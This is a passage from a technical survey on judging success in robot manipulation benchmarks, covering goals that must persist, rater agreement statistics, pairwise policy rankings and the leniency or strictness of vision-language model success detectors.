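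A door can touch its frame and then swing open again, or a worn latch can hold it for a minute before it slips. "Close the door" reasonably requires the door to stay shut by itself. If a child opens it an hour later, the robot has still followed the instruction. If the instruction were "keep the door closed", the robot would have to come back and close it again.

Watching a pot until it boils is a maintenance task with a natural end. If w means that the robot is watching the pot and b means that the water is boiling, the formula is w U b, where U stands for "until". A judge can verify this from a recording of the whole period but not from the last frame, which shows boiling water whether the robot stood by the hob or spent the time in another room.

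### Ten looks at a failed attempt

Many instructions are about how things should end up, but simulated benchmarks often accept a state that holds only for a moment. In the benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited, the checker runs repeatedly during the attempt. The attempt ends and counts as a success the first time the checker returns success, and it counts as a failure only if the time limit passes without one. The rule is ◇p with a deadline, where p is whatever the checker tests.

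With a learned success detector, each look is also another opportunity for error. Suppose an attempt has failed, and the detector has a 20 per cent chance of calling it a success each time it looks. If the errors are independent and the attempt ends at the first "success", the chance that it passes within ten looks is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If the detector also recognizes every real success, its balanced accuracy is 0.90 with a single look but only ½ × (1 + 0.11) ≈ 0.55 with ten, which is little better than guessing. The stopping rule causes the whole drop, because the detector's accuracy on each image is unchanged.

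Frequent checks have a similar effect in a simulator, even though its checker doesn't make random errors like these. A moving robot passes through many states, and each check may happen during one that the checker wrongly accepts.

One remedy is to require several passes in a row. The table gives the chance that a failed attempt passes at some point in ten looks, under three assumptions about the errors. In every column, a single look is wrong 20 per cent of the time. In the column for partly shared errors, one failed attempt in ten appears successful in every image, and each look at the other nine has a one in nine chance of error.

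| Rule | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | The same error in every look |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at the end | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Any one pass in ten looks | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Two passes in a row | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Three passes in a row | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Requiring three passes in a row works very well when the detector's errors are independent. When the errors are partly shared, no number of consecutive passes can bring the share of failed attempts accepted below 0.10, because one failed attempt in ten passes every check. If all the errors are shared, the rule has no effect.

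Real errors are likely to be correlated. If the camera angle hides the gap between a cup and the shelf, it hides the gap in every frame. Checks made close together also add little, since three consecutive frames of ordinary video span less than a tenth of a second. A view from another side, or a check some seconds later, gives more independent evidence. Errors from an unclear criterion are the most strongly correlated, because a detector that counts a cup at the back of the counter as "put away" will do so however many times it checks.

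A rule that requires consecutive passes also rejects some real successes. Suppose the cup is in place only for the last three checks, and the detector recognizes it 90 per cent of the time. The attempt will pass all three with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the rule rejects about a quarter of such attempts.

Frequent checks help a robot with a maintenance goal recover from detection errors. Suppose its detector overlooks a mess 20 per cent of the time and it checks the kitchen every ten minutes. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the same mess is 4 per cent over two checks and under 1 per cent over three. A false "tidy" therefore only delays the cleaning until a later check, whereas in an achievement task it ends the robot's work.

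### One second on a toppling stack

The one-second rule in SimAudit's repaired checkers specifies a length of time, so the number of checks doesn't matter. The stack of three blocks that passed the original checker and then fell within 60 milliseconds shows why the rule is useful. The original checker allows each block some overhang relative to the one below, but the overhangs add up.

Suppose three identical blocks, each 5 centimetres wide, are stacked so that each sits 2 centimetres further to the right than the one below. Each upper block's centre of mass is above the block that supports it, so both pairs would pass BEHAVIOR's test for "on top". But the upper blocks are 2 and 4 centimetres to the right of the bottom one, so their combined centre of mass is 3 centimetres to the right. The bottom block extends only 2.5 centimetres from its centre, so the stack topples. A programmer could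 add a test for the combined centre of mass, but waiting for a second catches this error and many others without anyone having to foresee them.

One second is a reasonable choice for falling objects because an object that drops from a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. The rule can miss slower changes, such as a wet towel that slides off its rail over half a minute or a door that drifts open.

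Requiring the result to last affected some policies much more than others. On RoboTwin 2.0, LingBot-VA lost 2 successes and π0.5 lost 15. In one case, a phone tipped over within a second of the robot placing it on its stand.

Even the repaired rule only requires the goal state to hold for one second at some point in the attempt, so a robot that knocked the stack over afterwards would still pass. To rule this out, a judge would have to check the scene again after the robot had stopped moving.

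In LLM4Robot-Bench, Yu and colleagues set conditions on the final state for each task. When the robot puts a marker into a cup, the marker must stay inside, supported by the cup, after the gripper has let go and withdrawn. When the robot puts a flower into a cup, both must remain stable. When it nests one paper cup in another, opening the gripper doesn't count as a release if the gripper still traps the upper cup. These rules would reject RoboTwin's early successes, in which the gripper still holds the object.

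An object can be stable while it moves. The benchmark allows a hat to swing on a coat rack as long as the correct branch supports it without the gripper's help. The benchmark also requires no extra waiting time. A checker that required zero velocity would reject a hat that is hanging properly.

Other tasks in the benchmark need no release. In one, the robot only has to hold a charger with its prongs lined up with a socket. In another, it pulls a drawer out by about 5 centimetres and pushes it back. As with petting a cat, the final state is the same as the initial one, so the criterion requires both movements, in that order.

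### Handing the task back

When an attempt ends also depends on whether the model can end it alone. In LLM4Robot-Bench's simulated trials, the model can signal that it is done, but the trial ends only if an independent evaluator confirms success. A premature signal therefore does no harm, and the model can continue until it reaches its limit on calls or time. On the real robot, the model's signal ends the trial, so a mistaken one can turn an unfinished attempt into a failure.

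A human operator can also end a real trial at the first accepting check. In the charger task, operators stopped the robot and accepted the attempt once the alignment looked adequate. All three real attempts passed, compared with two of three in simulation. A difference of one attempt is too small to show that the operators were lenient, and Yu and colleagues note that these judgements were subjective.

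For an achievement task, an evaluator can settle a dispute about stopping by checking the state. That doesn't work for maintenance, because a tidy kitchen doesn't show that the user no longer needs the robot. Telang and colleagues treat such a task as a commitment between two parties:

S(x, y, l, m, d)

The debtor x commits to the creditor y that, if l holds, x will maintain m until the discharge condition d becomes true. For example, a gardener might commit to keeping a customer's lawn green until the end of the year if the customer pays. The commitment can also end early. In the usual reading of this model, the creditor can release the debtor, while the debtor can only cancel.

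A household robot that has committed to keeping a kitchen tidy may stop at the agreed time or when the user says it can. It may also have to cancel early, perhaps because its battery is nearly flat. Cancelling is sometimes the right decision, but a judge shouldn't record the task as completed, even if the kitchen is tidy at that moment.

How the robot stops matters too. Harland and colleagues distinguish dropping a goal, where the agent just stops working on it, from aborting it, where the agent first does any necessary clean-up. Their rover notifies mission control before it abandons a scientific task. A robot that can no longer watch a pot should likewise turn off the hob or tell someone.

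If the user doesn't say when a task ends, the robot has to ask or rely on a default. "Keep an eye on the soup" almost certainly ends when someone serves the soup, but "keep the kitchen tidy" could mean this evening or every day from now on. A robot that stops at bedtime has completed the task if the user meant this evening but abandoned it if the user meant every day, and a recording of that evening can't show which the user meant.

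## How people disagree when they score robot attempts

A program can't read the exact state of a real kitchen, so researchers who test robots outside simulators usually rely on human judges. Judges' standards differ, so researchers can give them a written rule or ask them an easier question, such as which of two robots did better.

### Comparing two unnamed policies

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used such comparisons to rank robot policies. Evaluators at seven universities tested seven policies on the same type of robot arm. They had no shared list of tasks, so they arranged their own scenes and wrote their own instructions.

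The comparisons are double-blind. A central server picks two policies at random and connects the evaluator to them without revealing their names. The evaluator sets up a scene, writes an instruction and runs one policy until it completes the task or runs out of time. The evaluator then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the other policy. Afterwards, the evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing.

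A progress score of 0 means no progress and 100 means success. The score reflects the most progress the policy made at any point, so a robot that puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off can still score 100. Evaluators have no rule for the preference and decide for themselves what makes one attempt better than another.

In 11 per cent of the 612 comparisons, the preference didn't match the scores. Either the evaluator gave both policies the same score and still preferred one, or the preferred policy had the lower score. In one session, both robots took an object out of a bowl and earned full marks. The instruction didn't specify where the object should go, but the evaluator preferred the robot that put it on the table next to the bowl, because this was "the more natural thing to do".

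### From preferences to a ranking

A common way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every policy a strength θ:

p(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If policy A wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with policy B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap in strength is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If B leads C by the same gap, the odds of A beating C are 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A will win 90 per cent of the time. The model can therefore rank two policies that evaluators have rarely compared directly.

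The model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, but a task that is very easy or very hard for both policies reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into groups with different levels of difficulty:

p(A beats B) = Σ ν_t × q_A,t × (1 − q_B,t), over all groups t

Here ν_t is the share of comparisons in group t, and q_A,t is the probability that A completes a task in that group. This probability depends on A's general strength, the difficulty of the group and any particular advantage A has there. Suppose A completes 70 per cent of the tasks in one group and B completes 40 per cent. A succeeds where B fails in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent of comparisons, and B succeeds where A fails in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 per cent. In an easy group where they complete 98 and 95 per cent, these figures are only about 5 and 2 per cent.

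The software infers the groups from the preferences alone, so a group could reflect the tastes of certain evaluators as well as the difficulty of certain tasks.

To test the method, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task and scored their progress. This brought the total to 4,284 attempts, and the average scores provided a reference ranking. The ranking from pairwise comparisons matched this reference more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

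This shows that comparing two policies per task can replace scoring all seven, with less work. But the reference ranking comes from the same evaluators and the tasks they chose, so the result doesn't show that other people would have given the same scores.

### What a comparison avoids

Differences in strictness matter less when evaluators compare two attempts than when they score each one separately. An evaluator comparing two attempts to close a drawer doesn't have to decide how far open the drawer can be and still count as closed. A strict evaluator might give a drawer with a one-centimetre gap 60 points and a lenient one might give it 100, but both would probably prefer a drawer that is flush with the cabinet.

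The evaluators also wrote the instructions, so they knew what they meant. In the notation A(i, c, u), the evaluator is the user u. Someone who labels a stranger's video has to guess what the stranger wanted, so labelers can disagree even when the recording is clear.

Asking evaluators which attempt was better still leaves "better" undefined. Atreya and colleagues published seven examples in which two attempts had equal scores but the evaluator preferred one. Two of these preferences concern where an object ended up, and the other five concern how the robot behaved, such as whether it hesitated, dropped a computer mouse and picked it up again, or kept grabbing a cup it had already put down. The ranking counts all seven preferences as the same kind of win.

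Suppose policy A places objects more carefully and policy B works faster. If 60 per cent of evaluators care mainly about placement and 40 per cent about speed, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and leads by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41 in log-odds. A would have the same lead if everyone cared about placement and A placed objects better in 60 per cent of comparisons. A user who values speed should choose B in the first case, but the ranking can't show this.

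The policy an evaluator prefers may also have failed the task. In another published example, neither robot put a cloth on a screwdriver as instructed, and the evaluator preferred the one that left the cloth near a banana. A policy can therefore rank first without being reliable enough to use, which is one reason to report the progress scores as well.

Atreya and colleagues don't report how often evaluators agree. To measure agreement, a second person could watch the recordings and choose again, ideally without seeing the original choice. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a more recent benchmark, has a track that also ranks policies from pairwise trials on real robots and can prioritize pairs whose order is uncertain. The order may be uncertain because the policies are almost equally good or because evaluators value different things. More trials would give a better estimate of how often each policy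 wins, but only the evaluators' reasons could show why the order is uncertain.

### RoboJev's 65 ambiguous clips

Comparison doesn't much help someone who has a single recording and needs to know whether the robot succeeded. Chen (2026) faced this problem in *RoboJev* when testing a success detector on 200 clips that other people had published, each in a different dataset. One person labelled all the clips, calling 60 successes, 75 failures and 65 (32.5 per cent) ambiguous.

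Accuracy figures for these videos cover only the other 135 clips, of which the detector judged 126 correctly, or 93.3 per cent. If every ambiguous clip has a correct answer that the labeller couldn't determine, the detector's accuracy on all 200 could be from 63 per cent (126/200) to 95.5 per cent (191/200). Chen doesn't claim 93.3 per cent accuracy for the full set, and has published the ambiguous clips with the rest.

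The paper mostly attributes ambiguity to the recordings. A wrist camera may not show the object or its destination, and a video may end too soon. Chen describes the excluded clips as cases where a detector shouldn't confidently label something it can't observe. This suggests the main problem was unclear evidence, but the paper doesn't report how many clips were ambiguous because of the recording and how many because the instruction didn't specify what counted as success. A clip of a drawer with a visible one-centimetre gap could have received the same label as a clip that never shows the drawer.

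A second labeller could help separate the two causes by first describing the final state in each clip and then saying whether it satisfies the instruction. The original labels don't make this distinction, and Chen didn't measure how often a second person would agree with them.

Unclear cases are also missing from part of the detector's training data. The labels for about 10,000 public episodes came from AI models, and Chen kept an episode only if the models agreed and their average confidence was at least 90 per cent. This removes many doubtful labels but can't catch a mistake that the models share.

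### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who pass most attempts will often agree by chance. Suppose they judge the same 100 attempts as follows.

| | Rater 2 passes | Rater 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater 1 fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 attempts. If each had passed as many attempts as they actually did but chosen them at random, they would on average both have passed 0.88 × 0.87 ≈ 76.6 per cent and both failed 0.12 × 0.13 ≈ 1.6 per cent. They would therefore have agreed on about 78 per cent by chance.

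Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
κ = (0.85 − 0.781) ÷ (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa is low here because the raters rarely agree about failures. Of the 20 attempts that at least one rater marked as failures, both raters marked only 5 as failures.

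The same 85 per cent agreement can produce a much higher kappa. If both raters passed 43 attempts, both failed 42, and disagreed on the other 15, with one rater passing 8 of them and the other passing 7, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.70. The 95.4 per cent agreement that Lyu and colleagues report between PROVE's annotators is also hard to interpret without knowing how often each annotator chose each answer.

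Kappa doesn't show whether the raters disagreed about what they saw or about the standard.

### Three raters and seven finished scenes

*Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (Źróbek, Pulli and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which poor visibility was probably not the main problem. Three people scored computer-generated pictures of finished scenes from 1 to 10 for how well they matched a command. The raters judged the arrangement, not how the robot moved, so their scores concern success.

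The paper gives the average and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, for each scene. If the raters used whole numbers, readers can work out the three individual scores for each scene, because only one set fits both figures.

| Command | Average | Standard deviation | The three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bowl of fruits | 9.67 | 0.57 | 9, 10, 10 |
| Create citrus display | 8.67 | 1.15 | 8, 8, 10 |
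| Place the mug near the fruits | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6, 8, 10 |
| Prepare breakfast | 5.67 | 2.30 | 3, 7, 7 |
| Stack up the dishes | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Make a salty snack | 3.00 | 2.64 | 1, 2, 6 |
| Place the mustard in front of the dishes (impossible) | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10, 10, 10 |

The correct response to the impossible command was to recognize that the robot couldn't carry it out. Źróbek and colleagues conclude that disagreement grows with ambiguity, citing the narrow spread of scores for the bowl of fruits and the wide spread for the salty snack. Scores for "near" and "breakfast", which are also underspecified, have wide spreads.

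The evidence is suggestive at best. "Stack up the dishes" is fairly specific, but its scores are as spread out as those for "near". The scale also limits the spread when a result is very good. Three whole-number scores that average 9.67 can only be 9, 10 and 10, so the raters' close agreement about the fruit follows from the high average. Separating the effect of vagueness from the effect of poor results would require good and bad scenes for both vague and precise commands.

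Converting the scores into yes-or-no verdicts changes which commands seem contentious. With a pass mark of 5, the raters split over the breakfast, the dishes and the snack. With a pass mark of 7, they all reject the dishes and the snack but split over the breakfast and the mug "near" the fruits.

### Agreement about quality

Raters agreed much more closely in two larger datasets, but they were grading how well the robot performed rather than whether it succeeded. For example, a robot that drops a cup twice before putting it on the shelf may succeed but perform poorly. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, had three experts grade the quality of 908 attempts that had all passed a success test. In some of these attempts, the robot still collided with objects or seemed to succeed by luck.

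*Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) had ten experts score recordings of real robots from 1 to 10. Written criteria covered task completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. In unclear cases, the experts had to consider task completion first, then adjust the score for the other criteria.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between attempts and not from the raters. It was 0.88 for a single expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten. If r is the value for one rater, the value for the average of k raters is approximately

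k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

which gives 8.8 ÷ 8.92 ≈ 0.99 for ten.

However, the experts knew the outcome of each attempt before they scored it, so their scores could agree almost perfectly even if they would have disagreed when judging for themselves whether the robot had succeeded. The outcome also explains only part of the quality score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.53, where 1 would mean that they order the attempts identically.

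The ICC also depends on the mix of attempts. If the variance due to raters is 1 and the variance between attempts is 7.3, the ICC is 7.3 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 0.88. If a researcher removed the obvious failures and the variance between attempts fell to 2, the ICC would drop to 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67, even though the raters disagreed as much as before. In the quality-scored subset of Liu and colleagues' dataset, 37 per cent of the attempts are failures, which probably makes agreement easier.

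In *BOT-Scale*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate the quality of 800 simulated videos from 1 to 5. The ICC was 0.951 for their average rating, which corresponds to about 0.71 for a single rater. The paper's main text describes no rubric for these ratings. It does define criteria for specific faults, such as a badly placed object or a collision, but a separate group of annotators marked those.

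Neither dataset therefore shows how much a rubric improves agreement. To find out, researchers would have to give one group of scorers a rubric and another group only the instruction, have both score the same recordings, and compare the level of agreement within each group.

### Rubrics, single scorers and half points

A rubric can make raters agree even if its standard is wrong. In the kappa example, suppose 10 of the 15 split verdicts concern drawers with a one-centimetre gap that both raters can see clearly. All ten would become failures if the rubric required a closed drawer to be flush, and successes if it allowed a gap of two centimetres. Either rule would raise agreement from 85 to 95 per cent, but both raters would pass 80 attempts under the first rule and 90 under the second. The users still have to decide which rule matches what they want.

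Another way to make scores more consistent is to have one person score every attempt at a task. In the full test by Atreya and colleagues, each evaluator set a task and scored all seven policies on it, so a strict evaluator was strict with every policy. This makes the comparison between policies fairer but doesn't show whether a second scorer would agree. It can also distort comparisons between tasks. If a strict person scores the drawers and a lenient one scores the cups, the robots will seem worse at closing drawers than they are.

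Graded scores make borderline cases less important. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divided tasks such as making a sandwich into separate actions, scored each one 1, 0.5 or 0 according to written criteria, and averaged these scores for each attempt. If two raters disagree about whether an action was perfect or only partly successful, their scores for it differ by 0.5, instead of 1 under pass/fail scoring. But raters can now disagree about two boundaries, between 0 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 1.

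The average can also hide disagreement. Suppose one rater gives four actions 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1. Both raters' scores average 0.75, although they disagree about every action. An attempt with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 also averages 0.75, even if the missing action was the one the user cared about most.

Discarding unclear cases has the largest effect on the figures. If the two raters in the kappa example drop the 15 attempts they disagree about, their agreement rises from 85 to 100 per cent, and the success rate is 80/85, or about 94 per cent. With all 100 attempts included, the success rate could be from 80 to 95 per cent, depending on how someone settles the disagreements. Discarding unclear cases makes sense for testing whether a detector can recognize obvious successes, but the result doesn't show how the detector would perform on the full range of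 attempts a robot makes.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

Many researchers average raters' answers or take a majority vote. This treats disagreement as noise and works well if the raters are all estimating the same thing. For example, if three people estimate that a drawer is 8, 10 and 12 millimetres open, the average is probably closer to the truth than most single estimates. If the raters' errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so averaging four raters' estimates halves it. The experts in Liu and colleagues' dataset seem to fit this model fairly well, since they all applied the same criteria and knew the outcome.

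More raters don't help in the same way when people hold different standards. Suppose 60 per cent of people accept a cup on a hook as "put away" and 40 per cent don't. A majority of three random people will accept it about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 will accept it about 98 per cent of the time. The larger vote gives a much more stable label, but it still overrules the minority, as Housekeep's majority rule does.

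Disagreement among raters about the hook is unlikely to change the order of two policies that leave cups there equally often, because it affects both scores equally. But if one policy uses the hook and the other uses the cupboard, the raters' preferences could decide which one scores higher, and reporting the gap as a difference in skill would be misleading.

Researchers can learn more about why raters disagree by having each rater describe the final state before giving a verdict, and by showing some recordings twice. Raters who contradict their own earlier verdicts are probably making random errors, which averaging reduces. Raters who describe the same final state and consistently give opposite verdicts have different standards. Keeping the individual verdicts and reasons would therefore be better than storing only the majority answer.

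The distinction also affects how a robot should act on the labels. A detector trained on averaged labels might give a cup a 0.6 probability of being put away, either because the cup is hard to see or because only 60 per cent of raters accept its location. The number alone doesn't show whether the robot should look again or ask the user.

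## FailBench: vision-language judges that accept plausible end states

People can't watch every attempt when robots make thousands of them, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models to judge whether they succeeded. These models often accept failed attempts that look plausible, though a few reject almost every attempt.

### Turning a model into a success detector

The simplest method needs no extra training. The model receives one or more frames, the instruction and a question such as "Did the robot succeed?" If it assigns the probabilities p(yes) and p(no) to the two answers, the score is

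score = p(yes) ÷ (p(yes) + p(no)),

and the attempt passes if the score is at least 0.5 or some other cut-off.

Researchers can also fine-tune the model on recordings with known outcomes. An early example is SuccessVQA, for which Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo in 2023 to answer questions about success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, reports SuccessVQA's results. When a real robot inserted gears in view of a camera at an unfamiliar angle, the model's balanced accuracy was about 0.90, while a detector built for that task fell to between 0.51 and 0.78. On unfamiliar first-person videos, SuccessVQA scored only 62 per cent.

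### Thirteen detectors on 14 sources

Until recently, most tests of such detectors used recordings from a single collection, often the one the detector came from. For FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues combined 2,197 attempts (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) from 14 public sources, two of them simulated. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Most of the others were staged or created by altering a recording.

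FailBench tested six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for robot tasks but not for judging them, and five specialized failure detectors. The table gives the balanced accuracy of seven of the 13.

| Detector | Type | Average over sources | Best source | Assembly tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
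| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detection | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The best average, 0.77, means roughly one wrong verdict in four. The panel doesn't include leading models of late 2026 such as GPT-6 Astra, so this score isn't the limit of what VLMs can do.

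Navasardyan and colleagues inspected errors by hand and conclude that detectors mostly notice when the robot moves the wrong object. They tend to miss failures that depend on contact, such as a gripper that closes on nothing. In the assembly tasks, whether a peg is fully in its hole may be visible in only a few dozen pixels. Cropping images to the important region raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and the assembly score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

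### Why failed attempts pass

To see how these errors arise, Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B-it writes before it answers. The reasoning often included the deciding detail, but the model passed the attempt anyway. In one case, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer, and the reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning described the apple as visible inside the bowl. The model also counted a bolt as inserted once the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

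The researchers describe this as a tendency to presume success unless something proves failure. They caution that they followed no fixed protocol and read only a small share of one model's errors. But the scores on one source, REFLECT, are consistent with their description. All 30 of its recordings show failures, and the six general-purpose models judged 16 of them successful on average.

RoboTwin 2.0's observer, the model that watches its simulated runs, passed even more failed runs, 61 of 101 by Li and colleagues' reading of the published results. Its overall accuracy across all 130 runs was 43.1 per cent, so it must also have passed 16 of the 29 successful ones. It therefore passed 60 per cent of failures and 55 per cent of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.47. Its verdicts were not useful for telling successful runs from failed ones, which is a more serious fault than leniency.

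FailBench's abstract states that more reasoning effort does not reduce the bias towards success. Its evidence is that Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464. However, a model may write more on hard cases, which also produce more errors. The comparison does show that the errors don't come from unusually short reasoning. Testing whether more reasoning would help requires judging the same attempts with different amounts of it.

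### Unclear criteria in FailBench

FailBench mostly tests whether a detector can see what happened. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any whose label seemed wrong or ambiguous. They also left out the middle grades in three sources: "suboptimal" attempts, partial progress, and a score of 4 out of 5 for near-completion. People with different standards would probably disagree most about these attempts. The 0.77 therefore applies to fairly clear cases. Similarly, RoboJev's accuracy excludes the 65 clips its labeller found ambiguous.

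The bias may still affect attempts with an unclear criterion. For example, a better picture of the toy at the mouth of the drawer wouldn't settle how far inside it has to be. Navasardyan and colleagues say that the ambiguity in the cases they read came from either the camera view or an underspecified criterion, and that the model resolved both in favour of success. But they didn't count the two kinds separately, so FailBench offers only indirect evidence about unclear criteria.

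Some inconsistencies also remain in the labels because each source defines failure differently. In BotFails, one anomaly makes the whole episode a failure, so a robot that drops a cup and then puts it on the shelf would still fail. In PhAIL, 61 of the 67 failures are attempts that ran out of time. A detector given only the instruction and the recording has to classify attempts without these rules.

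Two of the detectors almost always answer "failure". The other 11 all gave the wrong verdict on the same 59 attempts. In some of these, the outcome may be hard to see. In others, the detectors may have applied a reasonable standard that differed from the source's. People would have to review the attempts to find out.

### Detectors that nearly always answer "failure"

Those two detectors are the specialist models RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B. On the FailBench attempts from its own dataset, RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53. Its developers had reported 80.6 per cent accuracy on 960 failures and 244 successes. A detector that always answers "failure" would score 79.7 per cent on that set, so the reported accuracy is almost no evidence that RoboFAC-7B can tell failures from successes.

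All five specialists scored lower on average than the general-purpose models they were built from. The gap was only 0.002 for Guardian, whose average benefits from two sources its own developers made, and 0.088 for ViFailback-8B. RoboJev shows a similar pattern. Li and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent on new attempts by a robot whose surroundings also appear in RoboJev's training data. On recordings from other labs, its AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the model it was built from. Fine-tuning may teach a detector patterns specific to one collection, including how often robots fail in it.

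The wording of the question probably affects the direction of the bias too. The GPT-4V critic from 2024, which had to look for undesirable behaviour, found fault with 94 per cent of good videos. A VLM that tends to answer yes when asked whether the robot succeeded may also tend to answer yes when asked whether anything went wrong.

### The price of a stricter prompt

A stricter prompt can make a VLM reject real successes as well as failures, as one study surveyed by Li and colleagues shows. The robot had to pick up a can and put it in the right place. With a generic prompt, the VLM accepted 26.1 per cent of failures as successes. A prompt optimized on three demonstrations reduced this to zero on the same clips, but the VLM then recognized only 68.8 per cent of successes. The new balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.688 + 1) ≈ 0.84, which is an improvement unless the VLM recognized more than about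 95 per cent of successes with the old prompt.

Which prompt is better depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose the old prompt recognized 90 per cent of successes, and call it lenient. If p is the real success rate, t the share of successes that pass and f the share of failures that pass, then

share of passed attempts that are failures = (1 − p) × f ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.26, the share of passed attempts that are failures is 0.182 ÷ 0.452, or about 40 per cent, even though the detector's balanced accuracy of 0.82 is higher than any average in FailBench. The table shows the expected results of both prompts for 1,000 attempts.

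| Real success rate (%) | Lenient: successes passed | Lenient: failures passed | Lenient: failures among passed attempts (%) | Strict: successes passed | Strict: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 234 | 72 | 69 | 31 |
| 30 | 270 | 182 | 40 | 206 | 94 |
| 60 | 540 | 104 | 16 | 413 | 187 |
| 90 | 810 | 26 | 3 | 619 | 281 |

When 30 per cent of attempts really succeed, the strict prompt avoids 182 false successes and adds 64 false rejections. This suits someone selecting training data, who would rather have 206 good examples than 270 good ones mixed with 182 bad ones. When 90 per cent succeed, it avoids only 26 false successes and adds 191 false rejections, so it is worth using only if a false success does more than seven times as much harm as a false rejection.

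The lenient prompt also makes policies look more alike. Policies that actually succeed 30 and 60 per cent of the time would score 45 and 64 per cent, shrinking a 30-point gap to 19. A researcher who knew t and f could correct for this, but only if t and f were the same for both policies.

False rejections can do a lot of harm while a robot is working. Li and colleagues describe a study of monitors that interrupt an attempt when they detect a failure. Even a monitor that caught every failure instantly would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms in more than 2 to 3 per cent of cases, because each one forces a needless restart. A real monitor with a false-alarm rate of 7.25 per cent did worse than no monitor.

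### Better robots, less obvious failures

A detector's error rate can change as the robot improves, even if the detector stays the same. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated arm that puts a cube in a shallow tray. In one type of failure, a hover, the gripper still holds the cube above the tray's floor. The judge, a VLM (Qwen3.8-27B), receives one final image from a low camera at the front. The tray's rim can hide the gap under a low hover but not under a high one.

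The researchers improved the arm's controller by repeatedly adjusting it to match successful attempts. The simulator selected these attempts, and the judge's verdicts did not affect training. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

| | Before training (%) | During training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 66.8 | 97.0 |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| Hovers that the judge passes | 31.1 | 50.0 |
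| Hovers that are below the rim | 31.3 | 52.6 |
| Attempts that are hovers and pass | 5.0 | 0.9 |

The judge passed a larger share of the remaining hovers, but there were so few of them that false successes became rarer overall. Its response to any given height hardly changed. Before training, it passed 431 of 499 hovers below the rim (86 per cent) and 66 of 1,093 above it (6 per cent). If these rates had not changed, the new mix of 91 low and 84 high hovers would still have raised the share that passed to about 48 per cent.

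The effect may be smaller with other robots. When Guan and colleagues adjusted the controller to match all attempts, good and bad, the share of hovers that passed still rose to 41.4 per cent, so about half of the increase came from the adjustment method itself. In this controller, the release height also affects the hover height, so learning to release a cube lower makes the arm hover lower too. A neural network might not link the two heights.

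The judge in the example of the cup and twelve places also scored lower on the more sensible robot. Researchers who measure a detector's errors on early attempts therefore need to measure them again as the robot improves.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

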